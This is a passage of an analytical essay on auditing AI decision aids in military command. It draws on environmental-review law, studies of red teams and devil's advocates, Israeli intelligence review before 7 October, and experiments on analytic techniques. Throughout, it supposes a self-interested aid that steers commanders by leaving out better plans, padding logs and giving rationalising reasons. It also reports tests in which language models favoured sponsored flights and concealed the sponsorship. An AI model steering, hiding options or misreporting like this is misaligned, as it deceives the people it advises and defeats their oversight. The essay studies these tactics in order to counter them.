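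In the model, however, secrecy has a drawback, since an aid that doesn't expect a rival plan will offer C and D instead of B. The commander can get around this by first saving the aid's list, then revealing their own plan and asking for anything better. The saved list shows what the aid offered before it saw the plan, and the second request gives the aid a reason to produce B.

### If the machine's ideas are better

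The main objection is that people's options may no longer be good enough to matter. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas that business students wrote in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4, using ratings from college-age consumers. Only 5 of the 40 best-rated ideas came from students. Rewriting the students' ideas in the AI's style did not significantly change their ratings, so writing style does not explain the gap. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much more capable. Product ideas differ greatly from battle plans, but the Air Force has begun to compare human and AI plans too.

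If the staff's plans keep losing, officers may stop putting effort into them, or commanders may stop reading them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that, among safeguards of this sort, the designs that reduce over-reliance most have often struck users as frustrating or cumbersome.

But the commander can use even a rejected plan to test the aid's list. Suppose the commander's own plan is worth 50. It is worse than C, so it doesn't raise the floor, but it is better than D, which is worth 40. If the commander asked for the two best plans, they now know that D was not one of them and can ask what else is missing. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that the aid failed to find the commander's plan, but that is also useful to know.

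Terwiesch and colleagues measured coverage similarly, by finding each student idea's closest match in a pool of ideas from the later GPT-4o. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance to the closest match fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea that was hardest to match, it fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Some student ideas therefore remained far from anything the model produced, but they weren't necessarily good, since the students' more unusual ideas often appealed less to buyers. A gap in coverage is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the aid left out something valuable.

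This test works only if people produce their options before seeing the list. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review of medical studies, reports that in 102,059 virtual appointments, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians had access to the list, this figure measures their agreement with the AI. It doesn't measure how often the list would have included the diagnoses they would have thought of alone.

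People can also contribute less than a complete plan. Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o the students' ideas and asked it to solve the same problems in different ways. On a scale where higher scores mean more varied ideas, its ideas scored 0.739, compared with 0.679 when it worked alone and 0.773 for the students. Randomly generated personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, worked at least as well as the students' ideas, with a score of 0.757. The variety of starting points seems to matter more than whether a person supplied them.

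If the aid is self-interested, it also matters who controls the starting points. A commander could ask for one plan that uses the river, one that avoids the town and one that delays the attack. Naming these categories takes a minute and makes it harder for the aid to list only variants of C. But the aid still chooses the plan within each category, so if A uses the river, the aid can offer a worse river plan instead. Another AI system could also supply starting points or whole plans, though it may share the first one's blind spots.

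### AI as an option generator

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue that generating options is the most ethical and valuable role for AI in command. The system would always offer more than one course of action and, when time allowed, give the pros and cons of each. It could also remind troops of the rules of engagement. People would still interpret the law, judge whether a lawful option was wrong, make the decision and answer for it. French and Lindsay expect a range of options to help people under stress, who may fix on one aim or see only two choices when there are more.

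The proposal leaves the choice to the commander but lets the machine draw up the list of options. As under the FDA's 2022 rule, an aid could comply by showing only C and D. Requiring an option drafted without the aid would fill part of this gap. French and Lindsay's worry about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise, is another reason to require one. They point out that the US Naval Academy dropped its celestial navigation requirement and later restored it. The skill gave sailors a backup if GPS failed and helped them recognise when it was malfunctioning. Officers who regularly draft their own plans would be better able to notice when the aid's list is flawed, even if its plans are usually better than theirs.

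## Does showing the rejected options reveal what was left out?

A staff with no time to draft its own plans can still ask what the aid discarded. The aid can name a few runners-up and give a reason for rejecting each. Software can log every option the aid generated and screened out. Or the aid can present options in a table that gives the same facts about each one.

| Disclosure | What it can expose | What it misses |
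|---|---|---|
| Runners-up with reasons | Close calls and weak reasons | Any reject the aid does not name |
| Complete log | Good options that the aid generated and dropped | Options the aid never generated |
| Comparison table | Missing facts and lopsided descriptions | Options outside the table, and false entries |

In the four-plan example, an aid steering towards C could name D and E as its runners-up and truthfully explain why each is worse. The disclosure would then contain the same throwaway plans that padded the list. A table of C, D and E would also lead the commander to C. Plan A would appear only in the log, and only if the aid had generated it.

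### Asking for a table

A table can still help against a slanted recommendation. Maier, Sopa and colleagues tested this on ten open-weight models in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Each model played a booking assistant on a travel site that had sponsorship deals with three airlines. The prompt listed two flights to Mumbai with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials.

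The researchers then added a short request to the traveller's message. They tried four versions and also ran them on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

| Added request | Sponsored flight, ten open models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
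| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| First list every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Maier and colleagues suggest that the table makes price dominate the decision, so an instruction to "favour" an airline has little influence. But the most effective request also included a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and a request with that rule but no table cut the rate to 2.4%. Nobody tested the table without the rule, so most of the effect may come from the traveller saying what mattered. Price also nearly settles a choice between two similar flights, whereas a commander weighing casualties against speed has no such simple rule.

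The steering was also easy to undo, because both flights were already in the prompt and the table only rearranged that information. The sponsorship cue was mild. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. A self-interested aid would presumably push harder as its stake grew.

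Such an aid could also steer the decision by choosing table columns that favor one option, so the columns should come from the commander's recorded criteria. As with scores, someone should check the entries independently of the aid.

### Alternatives in environmental review

US federal agencies have had to disclose alternatives for more than 50 years. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency that plans or approves a project with significant environmental effects must first publish a detailed statement comparing it with alternatives. The law does not dictate which option the agency chooses. For decades, regulations from a White House council also required agencies to explain briefly why they had eliminated other alternatives from detailed study.

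Recording a rejected option lets opponents contest its rejection. In a case about Mississippi levees before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, conservation groups objected that the Army Corps of Engineers had dropped two alternatives at a preliminary screening and never evaluated them in detail.

But an agency can also remove alternatives before the comparison starts, by stating the project's purpose narrowly. Cudahy (1997), in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, describes an example from southern Illinois. In 1989 the city of Marion asked the Corps for permission to dam a creek and create a reservoir for itself and a neighbouring rural water district. The Corps defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it compared the dam only with other single sources and never studied whether each could get water from a different place. The plaintiffs, who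 included affected landowners, pointed out that Marion could connect to an existing pipeline seven miles away.

Cudahy, writing for the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the real goal was more water for both users. He wrote that an agency could evade the law by contriving "a purpose so slender as to define competing 'reasonable alternatives' out of consideration". The court ordered the permit cancelled. Cudahy presumed the Corps had made the error inadvertently, but the statement was inadequate either way.

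Before that ruling, the Corps had published a draft statement, held a hearing, received over a thousand written comments and issued a final statement with a supplement, but none of these steps corrected the narrow purpose. The Corps' reasons for rejecting alternatives had revealed the problem years earlier. In its first, shorter assessment, it had dismissed some options because they used separate sources. A district judge noticed that the Corps had never explained why a single source was necessary, but the Corps made the same assumption in the full statement.

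An aid can narrow a commander's purpose in the same way. Suppose the commander wants to stop a convoy and the aid searches only for ways to destroy it from the air. The comparison then leaves out blocking the road. If the log shows 400 plans rejected for not being air strikes, an officer can ask who imposed that condition. If the aid applied the condition before generating any plans, the log won't contain those rejections. The commander should therefore write the purpose in general terms, and the log should include the wording the aid used for its search.

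### The law since 2023

Courts have disagreed about whose purpose counts. Cudahy acknowledged that the federal appeals court in Washington had let an agency consider only alternatives that met the applicant's goals. Congress amended the statute in 2023 without clearly settling the question. The old law said only "alternatives", as Legal Planet's *More Unforced Errors in the 2023 NEPA Amendments* (2024) points out. As amended, Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) requires a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. An earlier bill, summarised by the House Natural Resources Committee (2021), would also have required alternatives to meet the applicant's goals where applicable, but the 2023 amendments omitted that wording.

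The amendments also let a project's sponsor, which wants the project to go ahead, draft the statement, including its comparison of options, under the agency's supervision. The agency must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for it.

In 2025 the White House council rescinded its regulations, as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) notes. This ended the government-wide rule on explaining eliminated alternatives, so the details now depend more on each agency's own procedures, which agencies are still revising. Guillén's *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed "minor changes" to its procedures in June 2026.

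In May 2025 the Supreme Court also made statements harder to challenge, ruling 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that courts owe agencies substantial deference when reviewing them. According to Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*, this deference covers the choice of alternatives, provided it falls within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The case was about a railway's indirect effects and did not overrule *Simmons*, but it is now harder to argue that an agency defined a project's purpose too narrowly.

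President Trump signed another permitting law on December 3, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). Opponents had objected to its limits on the courts. Bookbinder wrote in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that, under the October version, judges could send an inadequate review back to the agency but could not cancel the permit in the meantime. After a 494-page amendment, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter from environmental law scholars (Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues, 2026), still listed "No Remedy for a Proven Violation" among the bill's faults, along with "Letting Developers Define the Question".

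Under the version Bookbinder describes, the Marion plaintiffs could have won their case while the city kept its permit. A headquarters faces a similar problem if its auditors can report a better plan but nobody has the authority to reopen the decision.

### Auditing a sample of the log

Disclosed alternatives are also useless if nobody reads them. The statement in *Seven County* ran to 3,600 pages, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Bagley (2026) concludes in *The Costs of Federal Permitting* that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from measures agencies and developers take to guard against losing in court. That is a reason to write at length for judges, regardless of what readers need to compare the alternatives. Since 2023, the law has limited statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, but citations and appendices don't count.

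An aid might log thousands of rejected plans in minutes, which no staff could read. Someone other than the aid can instead draw a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the rejects are better than the chosen plan, a sample of *n* contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose 1% of the rejects are better. A sample of 30 then contains at least one with probability 26%, and a sample of 300 with probability 95%. The reviewer must also recognise a better plan on reading it. If they recognise each one only half the time, *p* is in effect 0.5%:

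| Sample size | Chance if the reviewer recognises every better plan | Chance if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 14% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated. If all the better plans rely on an unfamiliar tactic, one reviewer may miss them all. Finding no better plans in a small sample is also weak evidence that none were rejected. Even if almost 10% of the rejected plans were better, a sample of 30 would contain none of them about one time in 20.

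Sampling the rejected plans can show that an aid regularly discards better ones, but it is unlikely to find a single outstanding plan. If plan A is the only better plan among 10,000 rejects, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. A self-interested aid can also make better plans harder to find by padding the log. If 100 of the 10,000 rejects are better and the aid adds 90,000 worthless plans, the chance that a sample of 300 contains a better one drops from 95% to 26%. Auditors can counter this by grouping near-identical plans and sampling from each group, or by having someone else score the whole log against the commander's criteria and then reading the top-scoring plans.

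At two minutes per plan, reviewing 30 plans takes an hour and reviewing 300 takes ten hours. Few commanders can wait that long, but auditors could review ten rejected plans from each of 30 past decisions. Their review would come too late to change those decisions, but it could show whether to trust the aid with the next one. Because a self-interested aid may discard good plans only when the stakes are high, the auditors should sample important decisions more heavily.

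### Who controls the log?

Random sampling stops the aid from choosing which rejected plans the reviewer sees, but only if the aid can't edit the log they are drawn from. Separate software should record each plan as the aid generates it, before any screening, and lock the log before anyone draws the sample.

The aid's stated reasons for a rejection may be rationalisations. Maier and colleagues ran another test in which the traveller asked to book the cheaper, unsponsored flight. The open models brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of trials, and in about 72% of those cases they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. A traveller checking the reasons in such a reply would not have found the sponsorship among them. People also give reasons that nobody can check. The Marion documents asserted that two water projects would cost more than one, without giving cost figures or specific proposals.

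Reviewers should therefore record their judgment of each sampled plan before reading why the aid rejected it. They can then test whether the reason would also rule out the chosen plan. If the aid rejected plan A for depending on a vulnerable bridge, but the chosen plan C depends on the same bridge, something else must explain the choice. A capable aid can find a reason that passes this test, but that reason can't influence a judgment the reviewer has already recorded.

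None of these checks can find a plan that the aid never generated. An aid that steers towards C can leave A out of its search, or log a version of A with an obvious defect, and the audit will show nothing wrong. Environmental law partly fills this gap. Since 2023, an agency announcing that it will prepare a statement has had to invite the public to suggest alternatives. In Marion, the plaintiffs suggested the pipeline.

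## Do red teams and devil's advocates find the missing option?

The Marion plaintiffs suggested the pipeline because they wanted to stop the dam. A headquarters can't publish its plans and invite objections, but it can appoint people to object. A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever they believe. A red team is a group assigned to attack another team's plan or assessment.

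Pope Sixtus V created the original devil's advocate in the late sixteenth century (Marchio 2023, *Analytical Tradecraft*). This official argued against making a candidate a saint but did not have to suggest a better candidate. A military critic with the same limited task can show that a plan is bad without finding a good alternative.

### An attack or an alternative

Suppose the aid in the four-plan example lists C and D (worth 55 and 40) and leaves out A and B (90 and 70). The outcome depends on what the red team produces:

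| Red team's product | Commander picks | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C | 35 |
| Accurate criticism of C | C | 35 |
| Criticism that makes C look 20 points worse than it is | D | 50 |
| Plan B | B | 20 |
| Plan A | A | 0 |

Accurate criticism of C changes nothing in the model because the commander already values C correctly. If the aid had exaggerated C's merits, such criticism could correct the slant. But a persuasive attack on C does harm when the only other plan on the list is worse. To counter the omission directly, the red team has to propose A or B.

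An attack could also help indirectly by leading the commander to reject both plans and order a new search. This benefit depends on whether people respond to criticism by looking for other options.

### Is an assigned critic better than none?

*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes the experiment closest to the case of a decision aid. Participants proposed strategies for a company after receiving an expert's analysis, devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry (in which the critic adds a counterproposal) or no help. The paper reports that devil's advocacy weakened the expert report's influence on participants' final recommendations. In written form, it also led them to think of more strategic alternatives than the expert's analysis did.

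However, people who received the written devil's advocacy thought of fewer options for the company's functional areas, such as marketing, than people who received no help. Criticizing a proposal may still keep attention on it. This is another reason for a staff to write down its own options before reading the aid's list or a critique of it.

Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose better ones than groups using expert advice or dialectical inquiry. Devil's advocacy may have done better than dialectical inquiry because it criticizes a plan without offering a counterproposal, so the group has to find its own alternatives. A single counterproposal may reduce the discussion to a choice between two plans.

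Both methods seem to do better than seeking consensus. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either method made better recommendations than their members did individually on average, whereas consensus groups did not. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) cite two reviews that also found benefits, one of them by Schwenk, but caution that the gain might come from the structured procedure rather than the dissent.

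Assigned criticism also has drawbacks. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro), an experiment with 25 groups, found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, but the groups took longer to produce plans. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than free discussion but also to more personal friction, which could make the chosen option harder to carry out.

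### Does it matter whether the critic means it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran two experiments comparing devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss compensation for an injured person. All of them initially favoured less than $150,000. The software showed each participant prewritten comments that appeared to come from the other three.

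In some groups, one of these supposed members argued for much higher compensation. The arguments were identical, but participants learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position, as if the exercise had helped them convince themselves.

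The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), had groups discuss a management problem and then list as many solutions as they could. An accomplice typed the same dissenting script in every group, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. Groups with a devil's advocate either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, or knew that the advocate believed the assigned argument. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions, and it did better than even the devil's advocate who was known to believe the argument. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part, partly because they can't change that person's mind.

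Experienced staff also responded more to real disagreement. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed on an option beforehand and others contained a real minority. The researchers introduced devil's advocacy in some groups of each kind. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement prevented this more effectively than devil's advocacy did. Differences in the members' confidence helped explain why.

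Genuine and assigned dissent can work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examines escalation, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put even more into it. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. Escalation fell in groups that disagreed at the start and also used a devil's advocate. A headquarters might therefore do best to give the role of devil's advocate to an officer who already objects to the plan.

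Most of these results are consistent. Assigned critics usually helped in the older experiments, which compared them with expert advice or consensus, but sincere dissenters helped more in the later ones. Nemeth's first experiment is harder to reconcile with the older work, since the devil's advocate there seemed to entrench people's views. But giving both kinds of dissenter the same script, which isolated the effect of sincerity, also prevented the devil's advocate from finding facts and arguments that nobody else had, as a good critic can outside the laboratory.

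### Disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps a group find an option that none of its members favours. Groups of three students chose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student received only some of these facts, which showed three strengths and three weaknesses for the best candidate and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others.

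The members of each group collectively had all the facts and could have identified the best candidate by sharing them. The researchers formed groups according to the students' first choices and gave some groups full information for comparison.

| Group | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
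| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement between supporters of two bad options therefore helped. These groups talked longer and brought up more of the facts. Discussions averaged 26 minutes across all the groups that disagreed, compared with 15 minutes in groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no facts about any candidate.

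Having someone support the best option helped much more, and giving everyone the facts helped most. But all four candidates were on the list, so the experiment tested whether groups could recognise an underrated option, not whether they could think of a missing one. Officers who disagree about C and D may study both plans more closely without thinking of A.

Other evidence on disagreement is mixed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that the first experiment of this type, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) found that real dissent improved decisions in groups without training. Teaching groups about their biases led them to discuss more information but did not improve their decisions.

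In *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025) combined many studies and found that teams with more conflict performed worse on average, even when the conflict was about the task rather than personalities. The relationship varied widely between settings, and it is a correlation, so poor performance may have caused some of the arguments. Still, the finding is a reason to prefer a limited period of dissent before a decision rather than permanent quarrelling.

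### Israel's review unit

Israel's military intelligence directorate created a unit to challenge its own assessments after it failed to foresee the 1973 war. The unit's popular name, Ipcha Mistabra, refers to arguing the opposite view. According to Marchio, the US intelligence agencies also tried to establish a devil's advocacy programme after that war. The Israeli unit still existed when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

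The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 television report that the unit's head gave four warnings in the three weeks before the attack. In a letter he wrote that December, which the report quotes, he said he had sent notes to senior military and political decision makers on 21 and 26 September and made the same case at intelligence meetings on 26 and 27 September. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, mainly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

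This is the officer's own account, written after the attack and reported by the press. The Israeli military's internal review, parts of which it published in early 2025, supports the wider picture. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) reports that the review found military intelligence believed Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. Analysts did not use the available contrary evidence to challenge that belief.

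If the warnings did reach decision makers, one possible reason they had no effect is that readers discounted them because disagreeing was the unit's job. However, Swan (2026), in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*, reports that the military dismissed an officer who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary" and disregarded signs reported by soldiers watching the border. These soldiers had not been assigned to disagree, so the unit's reputation for contrariness can't be the whole explanation. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* blames a military hierarchy that suppressed dissent and showed too little respect for women and junior staff.

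The warnings may also have been too general to act on. The officer's letter, as quoted, predicts a confrontation but gives no date, place or method. A commander could have accepted the argument and still not expected a mass invasion. Ynet's *Egypt spy chief flew to Israel 11 days before Oct. 7* (2026) describes a similar warning from Egypt, reportedly delivered on 26 September without a date or an attack plan. The prime minister's office denied receiving an Egyptian warning. More specific signs came much later. Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026) report in *October 7* that findings cleared for publication in November 2026 list five unusual indicators on the eve of the attack, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards and the Hamas military chief's move to an emergency shelter.

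The belief may also have been too entrenched for any critic to shift. Roll argues that political leaders shared it and had based their policy towards the Palestinians on it. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, points out that Israel had studied the 1973 failure for decades, yet repeated much of its groupthink and contempt for the enemy. Evidence about who heard what is still emerging. Roll wrote that, unlike in 1973, no senior figure had spent months promoting a different view. But Israelinfo's *Хроника проигнорированных предупреждений* summarises an October 2026 press investigation that reported that military and intelligence chiefs had given the prime minister dozens of direct warnings.

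These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each one mattered. One correct warning also doesn't show that the unit was good at forecasting. To judge that, we would need to know how many false alarms it raised and how many dangers it missed.

### How dissent becomes a ritual

A critic who always objects gives the commander no information by objecting. Let *w* be the share of assessments that are wrong, *h* the chance that the critic objects to a wrong one, and *f* the chance that the critic objects to a sound one. When the critic objects, the probability that the assessment is wrong is

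*wh* / (*wh* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

Suppose 5% of assessments are wrong. If the critic objects to everything, an objection leaves the probability that an assessment is wrong at 5%. If the critic objects to 60% of wrong assessments and 10% of sound ones, an objection raises that probability to 24%. A critic who objects routinely may still make arguments worth reading, but a busy commander has little reason to read them. Routine objection also affects how people see the role. *פרקליט השטן* ("Devil's Advocate"), an article in the Israeli military's journal, complains that the formal Hebrew term for intelligence review suggests a formulaic contrarian who is wise after the event.

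Critics may also lack the information they need to make a good case. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a book about the Israeli unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to internal documents. They describe a small department that can't go through all the material available to the analysts it reviews, and sometimes doesn't know what the analysts have already said or done. If it challenges them too harshly, it can damage relations and lose its place in their discussions, which may leave it less informed about what to criticise.

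Staffing can make this worse. If a headquarters fills its red team with officers nobody else wants and reassigns them after a few months, they won't learn the subject well enough to think of plan A, and other officers will have good reason to ignore them.

The Israeli officer's notes reportedly went to all the senior decision makers, but receiving a note does not oblige anyone to answer it. A review can also come too late. Once a commander has issued orders and units are moving, a better plan has to be good enough to justify stopping the current one. At that stage, the red team's work may only show that somebody reviewed the decision.

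### Giving a red team a better chance

A commander who wants to find omitted options should ask the red team for at least one complete alternative as well as a critique. Like the staff, the team should start work before it sees the aid's list. It should also be free to report that it searched thoroughly and agrees with the plan, because its objections will then carry more weight.

Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza distinguish four ways to run a review: devil's advocacy, a shadow approach, alternative thinking and peer review. They recommend balancing confrontation with dialogue so that analysts do not take criticism personally. They judge a review unit by whether it creates competition over how to interpret the evidence, not by whether its forecasts come true. They also found that the unit they studied was more effective when the intelligence chief trusted its head. This finding comes from one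 organisation's history, and the trust may have resulted from good work as well as enabled it.

The experiments support choosing people who already disagree. A commander could ask officers to record their preferred plan privately, as the students did in the pilot experiment, and then appoint the red team from those who disagree with the majority. This takes only a few minutes. If everyone agrees, someone could write a serious case against the plan. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Nemeth, Schlitz discusses an investment firm that does this. After choosing a stock, its staff spend several days writing about why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to real dissent as a procedure can get, but does not compare the firm's results with and without it.

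Another remedy is a separate organisation that makes its own assessments. Roll explains that the commission of inquiry into the 1973 war recommended stronger analysis units in Israel's foreign ministry and its foreign intelligence service, so that military intelligence would no longer dominate. The government never fully carried out these reforms. In 2023, however, military intelligence shared responsibility for assessing Gaza with the domestic security service, and both misjudged Hamas. A second organisation helps less if it shares the first one's assumptions.

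Requiring the commander to answer the red team's alternative in writing would at least prevent the commander from ignoring it without comment. The commander need only explain why the chosen plan is better, and should cite a fact that someone can check. Even a poor answer gives the red team something specific to dispute and helps later reviewers see whether anyone considered the alternative. The commander has to reply before the orders go out, so the rule suits deliberate planning better than emergencies.

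### When the red team uses the same aid

A red team that works only from the aid's briefing inherits the briefing's gaps. In the earlier example, the aid undervalued plan A because its map lacked a new bridge. A red team using that map would undervalue A too, and its agreement would make the mistake look better tested than it was. Debate couldn't correct the error. Discussion helped in the pilot experiment because each student had facts that the others lacked. Officers who have all read the same AI summary have far fewer facts to pool.

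Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza expect this problem to grow. They warn that the volume of data is widening the gap between reviewers and the organisations they review, that reviewers are falling behind in technical skill, and that people increasingly trust automated results. A self-interested aid could exploit this. If the red team asks for C's weaknesses, the aid can supply objections that are easy to answer, which would make C look stronger.

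The team therefore needs some information that doesn't pass through the aid. It could draw its own random sample of the original reports and compare it with the aid's summary, or telephone the engineers and ask which bridges are open. *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that Israeli military intelligence has been moving closer to the battlefield and expanding its work in the field since 2023. But direct reports are not enough alone. The Cipher Brief notes that isolated reports about Gaza failed to convey the threat, and cites a former head of the review unit who held that strategic warning must draw on all sources. A red team would also need the time and skill to turn what it finds into a case for a particular plan.

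When there is no time for that, the team can still mark which facts behind the plan somebody has confirmed independently. If the case for C depends on eight facts and seven come only from the aid, the commander should give the red team's approval little weight as an independent check.

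## Do structured analytic techniques protect the decision?

How much a red team finds depends heavily on who is in it. Structured analytic techniques are meant to make scrutiny more routine and reduce error by giving analysts written step-by-step procedures. US intelligence agencies widely adopted them after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, and a 2004 law required their use.

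*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the think tank RAND, sorts the techniques into three groups. Diagnostic techniques lay out the assumptions and arguments behind a judgment. Contrarian techniques, such as devil's advocacy, challenge it. Imaginative techniques look for new perspectives and scenarios. For someone who suspects that a list is incomplete, it matters more whether a technique can add new items or compares those already on the list, and the best-known technique mainly compares existing items.

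### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer, the CIA author who described the fault-tree experiment with mechanics, devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark each piece as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
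4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the evidence against each hypothesis and favour the one with the least.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on how one reads a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Identify future events that would support or undermine them.

The hypotheses usually explain a situation rather than propose plans, but plans depend on those explanations. Suppose an enemy brigade has halted outside a town as a decoy, to draw defenders away from a river crossing. An aid offers the staff two explanations, that the brigade is waiting for fuel or that it is preparing to attack. The last column shows the explanation the aid left out, that the brigade is a decoy.

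| Evidence | Waiting for fuel | Preparing to attack | Decoy (not listed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel trucks arrived two days ago | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The artillery has stayed behind | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Vehicles are parked in the open | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| **Items against** | **1** | **2** | **0** |

The staff conclude that the brigade is waiting for fuel. No evidence counts against the decoy explanation, but the staff can't select it from the matrix because it has no column. Both listed explanations conflict with some of the evidence, which suggests that the list may be incomplete. But real reports contain errors, so a single conflict may not persuade a busy staff to reconsider the list.

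The first step is to list every possibility, but the method gives analysts little help in doing so. Step 5 ignores supporting evidence, so if four reliable reports strongly support one hypothesis and a fifth strongly contradicts it, that hypothesis can lose to one with no support and only a mild contradiction.

### Experiments on ACH

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to learn and use ACH or to work without it. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or being employed, were in each tribe. The most probable tribe was the Conda, at 46%.

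Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have produced 25%. Only five trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. ACH has no step for background rates such as the tribes' population shares, and only three trained analysts took these shares into account, compared with 13 untrained analysts.

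The researchers also asked for the probability of each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% among trained analysts and 154% among untrained ones. The trained analysts' estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the untrained analysts. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that ACH does harm. The confidence interval for the difference in error ran from about 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, which is stronger evidence against a large benefit.

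Training did help analysts judge how useful each characteristic was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the characteristics' statistical value, compared with 0.17 for untrained analysts. But trained analysts who rated the evidence well were no more accurate than those who rated it badly, so they apparently failed to use this knowledge to improve their estimates.

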